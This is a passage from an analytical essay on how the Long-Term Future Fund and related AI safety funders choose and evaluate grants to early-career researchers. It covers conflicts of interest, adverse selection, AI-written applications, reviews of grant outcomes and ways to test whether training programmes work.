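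The fund was evidently willing to back such people when they did apply. By May 2021 it had given Wentworth $35,000 for independent research. Four of its six managers had given his application the maximum score, one had given it a lower score, and one had not scored it. Hubinger was a guest manager in that round and later spent some time as a permanent manager. Public writing can be very persuasive evidence, but it takes a lot of unpaid time and suits people who enjoy writing for that audience.

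### Friends, housemates and recusal

The 2019 reports openly describe how well some managers knew the people they recommended. Lynn was living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him when the fund made its grant, an arrangement that lasted about a month and a half. Zhu disclosed this, and Habryka wrote a separate assessment to compensate. Zhu had also founded a company with Srinivasan, and he recommended a $20,000 grant to Alexander Siegenfeld, a friend since their undergraduate years, for research on complex systems.

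At that stage the rules were informal. A manager with a possible conflict noted it in a shared spreadsheet, the others decided whether that manager should withdraw from the vote, and any manager could veto a grant. Habryka (2020) published a draft of a stricter policy in *Request for Feedback*. A manager would have to withdraw if the applicant was a close relative or a romantic partner, either current or from within the past year. A manager who shared a house or a close friendship with the applicant would have to disclose it publicly but not withdraw. The draft's example of a close friendship was spending about four hours a month together, one-to-one or in small groups. An ordinary friendship required neither disclosure nor withdrawal. Zhu could still have voted on Lynn's grant under the draft policy.

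Several readers thought this was too lax. One wanted managers to withdraw from decisions about close friends and active collaborators. Jonas Vollmer thought withdrawing would do little harm, because the manager could still share what they knew and let the others vote.

Habryka expected recusal to work badly. Usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to judge it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. In his experience, people who withdrew from a vote also stopped arguing for the grant, and a part-time committee did not have time to reconstruct their reasoning. He thought the fund would then miss some of its best grants, and managers would have a reason to avoid getting to know promising people. He preferred to disclose the relationships and let donors object.

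One later grant suggests that he was too pessimistic. In the May 2021 round, Adam Shimi applied for $60,000 to move from theoretical computer science into alignment research. Hubinger had been working with him and was mentoring him for about an hour a week, so he took no part in the vote or the final discussion. Gleave investigated instead, and the fund made the grant. But Shimi had a doctorate and several public posts that Gleave could read. With a less proven applicant, the friend's private knowledge may be most of the evidence. The fund then loses more if the friend withdraws, but a biased judgement is also harder for anyone else to spot.

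Disclosure became a weaker safeguard as the fund grew. Bergal stopped requiring detailed public write-ups because the managers had too many applications to evaluate, and allowed some grants to go unreported. Unreported grants made up 11% of the funding the LTFF recommended between January 2022 and April 2023. Bergal believed allowing them brought in better opportunities, but donors could no longer see every relationship and judge for themselves.

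Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, replied to Bergal with the broader criticism that managers had very little time, so they relied on personal networks and other people's impressions. She said this made applicants they knew much more likely to get funding, and made the LTFF less likely to notice promising people from outside effective altruism and its neighbouring communities. Kagan had left because of other commitments after FTX collapsed, and stayed away because she had become sceptical of moving money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision".

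Her remedy was to hire managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal doubted this would work because, in her experience, weaker evaluators sometimes rejected a very good proposal or missed a serious problem, and she ended up rereading the application herself. The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time team, which is closer to Kagan's model. Caleb Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that he wanted to preserve a place where individuals could apply at any time "without needing an introduction". An open form lets outsiders apply, but someone still needs enough time to evaluate their applications properly.

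### When other funders have already refused

A grantmaker also has to ask why nobody else has funded the applicant. If other funders chose first and chose well, those who remain will be weaker on average than the original group, an effect economists call adverse selection. Gleave said this was a big reason he hesitated to fund doctorates. Most strong candidates can get money from a government, a university or a supervisor, so the LTFF would see a disproportionate number whom those funders had rejected. He still supported giving $250,000 to Amon Elders, who had offers from Oxford, Cambridge and three other universities. Few British funding schemes accepted applicants from abroad after Brexit, so Elders had been ineligible for most of the usual funding.

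The lack of a grant from another funder is stronger evidence against an applicant when that funder has seen more of the applicants. In an invented example, 30 of 100 applicants are strong, and another funder supports 80% of the strong applicants it sees and 20% of the weak ones. If it has seen all 100, it leaves 62 unfunded, of whom only 6, or about 10%, are strong. If it has seen a random tenth of them, about 29% of the unfunded applicants are strong, almost the same as the original 30%.

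*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linchuan Zhang, 2023) describes cases, with details disguised, in which a funder had good reasons to refuse a grant but could not publish them. One academic proposed a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was common there. Some applicants had already received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and reported nothing, or had produced mediocre work. In other cases Zhang found credible evidence of plagiarism, invented data or harm to colleagues. Some private donors funded projects because they were confident that the LTFF would do so, when it had already refused.

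Zhang included a case in which his caution was misplaced. He was looking into some minor concerns about an applicant when he learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. He followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. He also stressed that the managers rejected most applications because they didn't expect the results to justify the cost, not because of misconduct.

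Austin Chen, a founder of the funding platform Manifund, questioned whether screening out harmful projects deserved much effort. He gave an example in which one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. Funding all 100 does 600 units of net good, and strict screening might exclude the one success. If instead two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all does 1,000 units of net harm. Chen thought the first case was closer to reality. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, had pointed out that failed projects in this field can do real damage, whereas a failed start-up only loses its investors' money.

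Funders could share what they know about applicants. By 2023, the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been doing so semi-systematically for about a year. One reader objected that private sharing would spread subjective opinions that applicants could not see or answer. Zhang would share judgements of unpublished work and concerns about character, but not opinions of public research that other funders could read for themselves. The objection is strongest for newcomers, because they may have nothing to counter a bad impression that someone passes on, while an established researcher can point to years of work.

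### What funders ask for in 2026

The ARM Fund favours applicants with relevant past work but is "very open" to those with no experience in AI safety who show other signs of promise. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications to its career programme jointly with BlueDot Impact for several weeks, though Coefficient would still make the final decisions. Joint evaluation may save time and catch mistakes, but someone who applies to both organisations may now get one judgement instead of two.

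Fellowships now do some of the selection for grantmakers. Julian Hazell (2026) reports in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that MATS, a research training programme, began with five fellows and now runs several groups a year of around 100, admitting 4–7% of applicants. A place on such a programme gives a grantmaker a recent outside opinion of the applicant, usually from people who have seen them work.

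AI has probably made written applications less useful as evidence. According to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026), applications to 12 research funders around the world were 57% higher on average in 2025 than in 2022. Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which support early-career researchers, rose 142%. The analysis links the growth to academics using AI to write their bids, though other pressures on research budgets may have contributed. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded*, researchers describe a "quality compression" in which weak proposals improve while the best stay much the same, so reviewers find it harder to tell excellent ideas from adequate ones.

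These are general research funders, so the figures are only indirect evidence about AI safety. But a small fund that judges beginners is more exposed, because the application may be most of its evidence. Work samples, such as a tidy literature review or a working experiment, used to show that an applicant could do the work, but now a grantmaker must also ask how much of it an AI did. Habryka found Turner's public notes useful because they showed Turner's thinking as it developed, which a polished final product shows much less. Supervised contests, live conversation and references from people who have worked with the applicant should remain more reliable.

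Most of these methods take time or connections. Hazell, who worked at Coefficient Giving until early 2026, estimated with low confidence that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time people were investigating AI safety grants worldwide. He regularly saw his organisation reject or delay proposals that might have been good enough, because it had too few people to evaluate them. If grantmakers trust written applications less and have no more time for interviews, they are likely to rely more on people they already know.

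## What became of the early-career grants

Nobody has published a success rate for the LTFF's grants to newcomers. The closest substitute is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), a review of the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Recipients had had at least two years to produce something by then, and Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for their work. He worked quickly and contacted few people. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the project, had received one of the November grants. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 into five groups.

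| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Without the six that Sempere could find little about, the figure is 11 of 17, or 65%. If all six succeeded, it is 17 of 23, or 74%. Including the five excluded grants, the success rate could be anywhere from 39% to 79% of all 28. The known successes received only about 41% of the money, because the six obscure grants were larger, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000 for the rest.

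Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate" but didn't say how he had calculated it. He may have been counting money rather than grants, or he may have included the five excluded grants in the total. He at first tended to assume that the obscure projects had failed, but when he followed up on some, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. Chance also matters with so few grants. Even if the 17 he could judge were a random sample of a much larger set, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 41% to 83%.

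Sempere counted a grant as a success if it achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable, so a workshop that ran as planned counts as much as an important piece of research. He found the success rate a little disappointing but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. One reader thought so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. The success rate doesn't show which of them was right, because a single grant could have produced nearly all the value. Sempere said that leaving out total value was one of the things he liked least about the review.

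Readers also can't calculate a rate for newcomers from the review, because the two rounds mixed them with experienced people and organisations. MIRI and Ought received money in both. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund also supported Shahar Avin, whose past work the managers already knew, and a two-year postdoctoral position at Harvard for the psychologist Lucius Caviola. Sempere counted only one upskilling grant. He published just two of his individual verdicts, both favourable, and both recipients were already doing the work when they applied. One was Robert Miles, whose videos averaged about 20,000 views before his $39,000 grant and 107,000 in the two years after it. The other was Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who received $50,000 for an existing community centre in Moscow.

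Sempere shared the remaining verdicts privately with some of the fund's managers. He didn't publish them because he thought that most grantees had taken a reasonable risk, that his judgements were speculative, and that a mistaken one could do real harm to a private person. The 23 grants are less than 3% of the more than 820 that the LTFF eventually made, by EA Funds' count, and they predate most of its growth.

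### Experience and unpaid work

According to Sempere, grantees with past experience of the work they proposed "seem to have done significantly better", though he gave no numbers. Someone else who had read the private version had a similar impression, and added that what mattered was having already produced something of value, which they distinguished from seeming prestigious.

Experienced grantees probably do better to some extent, as most employers would expect, but a quick public search would tend to exaggerate the difference. Experienced people are more likely to have a website, co-authors or an audience, so their results are easier to find. A newcomer who spends a year studying and then takes a job may leave almost no public record. Experienced applicants also often propose to continue what they already do, which is easier to achieve than a change of career.

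The small sample is also a problem. Suppose nine of the 17 grants that Sempere could judge went to experienced people, and eight of those succeeded (89%), compared with three of the other eight (38%). If he had misjudged one grant in each group, the true figures might be 78% and 50%. Even a large, real difference would not show that grants to experienced people did more good, since some of those people would have done the work anyway.

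Sempere thought his finding suggested a model in which people pursue a direction for free, show that they can do it, and are paid later. He noted that the model "has tradeoffs" but did not list them. The most obvious, as with paying for past work, is that many people can't work unpaid first, such as those with a family to support, debts or a visa tied to their job. The fund's success rate would rise, but partly because unsuccessful attempts would happen before it paid anyone and so would not appear in its records.

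A small first grant can produce the same evidence without months of unpaid work. Zhang and colleagues describe a $1,500 grant to Joshua Clymer, who had worked on communications and building up the AI safety field but had never done a technical safety project. He used the money to rent computing power for experiments on whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. They mostly did not, and Clymer and his co-authors published a paper and a benchmark, so the next funder could read his research. But the grant paid only for computing, and Clymer still had to support himself while he worked.

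### What the managers say about their own grants

When Asya Bergal stepped down as the LTFF's chair in 2023, she named seven public grantees that stood out to her as great. Three had substantial records. David Krueger was an academic with his own AI safety research group, Vanessa Kosoy had been publishing alignment theory for years, and experienced forecasting researchers ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity. Miles already had an audience but was not yet well known. The other three were new projects: the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, the interview podcast AXRP, and MATS.

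Some new projects come from people already in the field, such as AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, who was doing a doctorate in AI safety. None of the seven grants simply paid someone to learn. This fits Sempere's finding, but Bergal was naming the grants that came to mind, and upskilling grants are unlikely to be among them because the results of a successful one appear years later under an employer's name.

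Jonas Vollmer was more critical, saying in the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 session that some of the April 2019 grants "weren't good" and that some of the public criticism had been correct. He would not name them, to avoid harming the recipients, and he believed that later improvements would prevent such mistakes. He seems to have been judging the managers' decisions more than the results. A poor decision can turn out well, so we can't infer from his remark how many of those grants achieved anything.

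The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had no systematic record of what became of the early-career grants. Every grantee had to submit a progress report, but the managers checked past work in detail only when considering renewals, so they knew most about the people who came back for more money. Otherwise they looked back informally, mostly at grants that had been controversial or seemed to have gone very well or very badly. They did not make formal forecasts either. Oliver Habryka said that a useful set of forecasts for his own work on LessWrong took him at least five to ten hours, which would be hard to justify for a $20,000 grant.

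One manager suggested using the scores from the original votes instead. The fund could check how the grants that had divided the managers turned out, and learn whether to trust one person's enthusiasm or wait for agreement. The fund does not appear to have published such an analysis. In 2024 a manager said the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluations but was unhappy with the results.

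Renewals are better evidence than a web search because the managers read the earlier work before paying again. Zhang and colleagues report that the LTFF was Miles's first significant funder, was consistently happy with his progress, and gave him $121,575 for another year in its 2023–24 reporting period. They also note that he hadn't released a video for about a year, and that his other projects seemed less valuable than his YouTube channel. However, the fund was evaluating its own grantmaking here.

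Outside evaluators have mostly examined how the LTFF chose its grants. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), Giving What We Can recommended the fund to donors because it had high-quality applicants and "a good basic process" for choosing among them, but asked the managers to record more of their reasoning. Giving What We Can spent an average of about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence, which is too little time to trace hundreds of careers. In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) assessed a similar fund run by Longview Philanthropy and explained that results are hard to use in this field because experts often disagree about whether a grant did good or harm, and there are no widely accepted measures.

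Giving What We Can does not apply its 2023 conclusion to the Transformative AI Fund, which it expects to evaluate in early 2027. Similarly, Caleb Parikh writes in *Closing the LTFF* that the old fund's track record mostly reflects particular people's judgement.

### Some individual careers

Gabriel Mukobi, whose application had led the managers to weigh a degree against independent research, received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford. According to Zhang and colleagues, he reported that the money let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs. He produced several publications, was accepted by four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to, and finished early enough that he didn't need the whole grant. But he was not an unproven candidate, even though he was early in his career. He had perfect grades as an undergraduate, had interned in an alignment lab and had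 started Stanford's AI alignment group, so he might well have reached a doctoral programme without the LTFF.

The Long-Term Future Fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, or about $160,000. He and his colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The fund also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of their paper. Linchuan Zhang counted work on these methods, by independent researchers and by the AI company Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. He believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported.

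A senior figure in technical AI safety strongly disputed this account when Zhang circulated a draft. This person thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable because only it gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on the method. Zhang found the argument plausible but said he lacked the expertise to decide. If Anthropic would have published much the same result anyway, the grants may have done more good by training researchers than through the paper.

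Zhang and colleagues chose these cases as highlights. If only one in a hundred of the LTFF's more than 820 grants had turned out well, the fund would still have about eight successes to report. Less successful grantees also have more reason to avoid publicity. In the same reporting period, 25 recipients asked the fund to leave their names out of its public reports, and another 13 asked for no public report at all, though many may simply have wanted privacy.

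The disappointments that become public are no more representative. In 2024 a critic of EA Funds pointed to the LTFF's 2022 grant of $100,000 to a small games company for a video game about AI safety, which had not appeared. The manager who had evaluated the proposal agreed that the grant was bad in retrospect, though the developer might still release something, and said that most early-stage projects of this kind produce little. The company had some relevant experience, since it had already released a game, so this grant is clearly an exception to Sempere's pattern.

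### Results from training programmes

Fellowships and courses take many of the same people as early-career grants, and more of these programs publish results. MATS, the largest source of data, says in its call for summer 2026 applicants that it has supported 446 fellows and that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. In another notice, MATS specifies that the 80% refers to alumni who graduated before 2025, which leaves out the large recent groups.

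MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It did not give a response rate, and it warned that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful. MATS wrote in its summary that 50–80% or more of them worked for AI safety organisations, but the figures in its table work out at about 95% of the 106 people covered. About 64% of those 106 had published something since the programme, though the rate was much lower in the most recent groups, who had had less time.

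"Working in AI safety" can also include people who live on grants. When MATS followed up 18 participants about five months after its spring 2024 extension, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but 33% were doing independent research. If a fund pays someone to do independent research and then counts that research as a good outcome, it is counting its own grant as evidence of success. A job at an AI company is also ambiguous, because the work may not be on safety. An earlier MATS report listed two alumni at Anthropic working on pretraining, which makes models more capable, although one of them also worked on alignment.

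None of this shows what the alumni would have done otherwise. Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who had not taken part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact reported that 25% of graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term. In an earlier MATS survey with a 46% response rate, 30% of the alumni who responded said they would have taken part without a stipend. They might have entered the field anyway. The same figure suggests that the stipend mattered to many of the others, which is another reason to doubt the model of working unpaid first.

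In an outside assessment, Sam Holton estimated that 5–10% of participants in AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, became AI safety researchers because of it, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. A $30,000 grant to one newcomer would match the top of that range only if it were certain to produce a researcher who would not otherwise have become one. The comparison is rough because Holton's figures don't account for how good the researchers are, and because the camp attracts people who are already interested in the subject.

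MATS (2026) bears more directly on Sempere's finding, because it compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. In three groups of fellows, the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. A publication record was the most consistent predictor. Scores on a standard coding test helped applicants get in but had almost no relationship with the ratings. This supports giving some weight to past work, but the data cover only people MATS had already selected. The applications might have predicted ratings much better if MATS had admitted applicants at random.

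Experts' first impressions are also unreliable, as *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* argues. Thomas-Walters cites an exercise from it in which a senior researcher looked back at 60 juniors and compared early and later ratings of their promise on a ten-point scale. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings changed considerably, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two who later did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". A fund that used such ratings to pick only the most promising newcomers would probably have rejected at least one of them.

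### What a stronger test would look like

A better test is to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, because the two groups should be about equally able. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt did this in 2018 for a Dutch early-career research grant. Over the next eight years, those just above the cut-off received more than twice as much research funding as those just below it, partly because those who missed out applied for other funding less often. The winners' later grants would have made the funder look excellent at picking talent, even though the two groups had started out almost equal. Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019) studied junior applicants to the US National Institutes of Health. Those who narrowly missed a grant were more likely to drop out of the agency's funding system, but those who stayed later published more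 influential work than the narrow winners.

The LTFF had the scores for such a comparison. Its rising bar would have helped, since an applicant who averaged 2.3 would have received a grant in early 2022 but not in 2023, although the job market also changed in between. To learn about junior researchers, an evaluator would need to compare winners and near misses among newcomers, do the same among established applicants, and see where a grant made more difference. A simple comparison needs about 170 people on each side of the cut-off to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share still working in the field. The evaluator would need that many newcomers and that many established researchers.

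Thomas-Walters suggests pooling several programmes to reach such numbers, and using public information about jobs and publications instead of a survey. Past applicants would have to consent, or the programmes would need another legal basis for using their data. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied that Coefficient Giving had already investigated MATS's impact in detail but had not published the results. He also argued that MATS mainly aims to speed people up, and that it cannot risk weaker intakes for an experiment when advanced AI may be only a few years away. Thomas-Walters answered that her design uses past decisions, so no programme would have to change whom it admits.

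A commenter who had rated hundreds of applicants for another programme, ML4Good, raised a more serious difficulty. In a class of 15, the top three participants often seemed to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a comparison at the cut-off would never include them. Thomas-Walters thought these participants were also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme might make more difference to those near the cut-off. She acknowledged that her test would help a programme decide whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, but not necessarily show whether the programme should exist.
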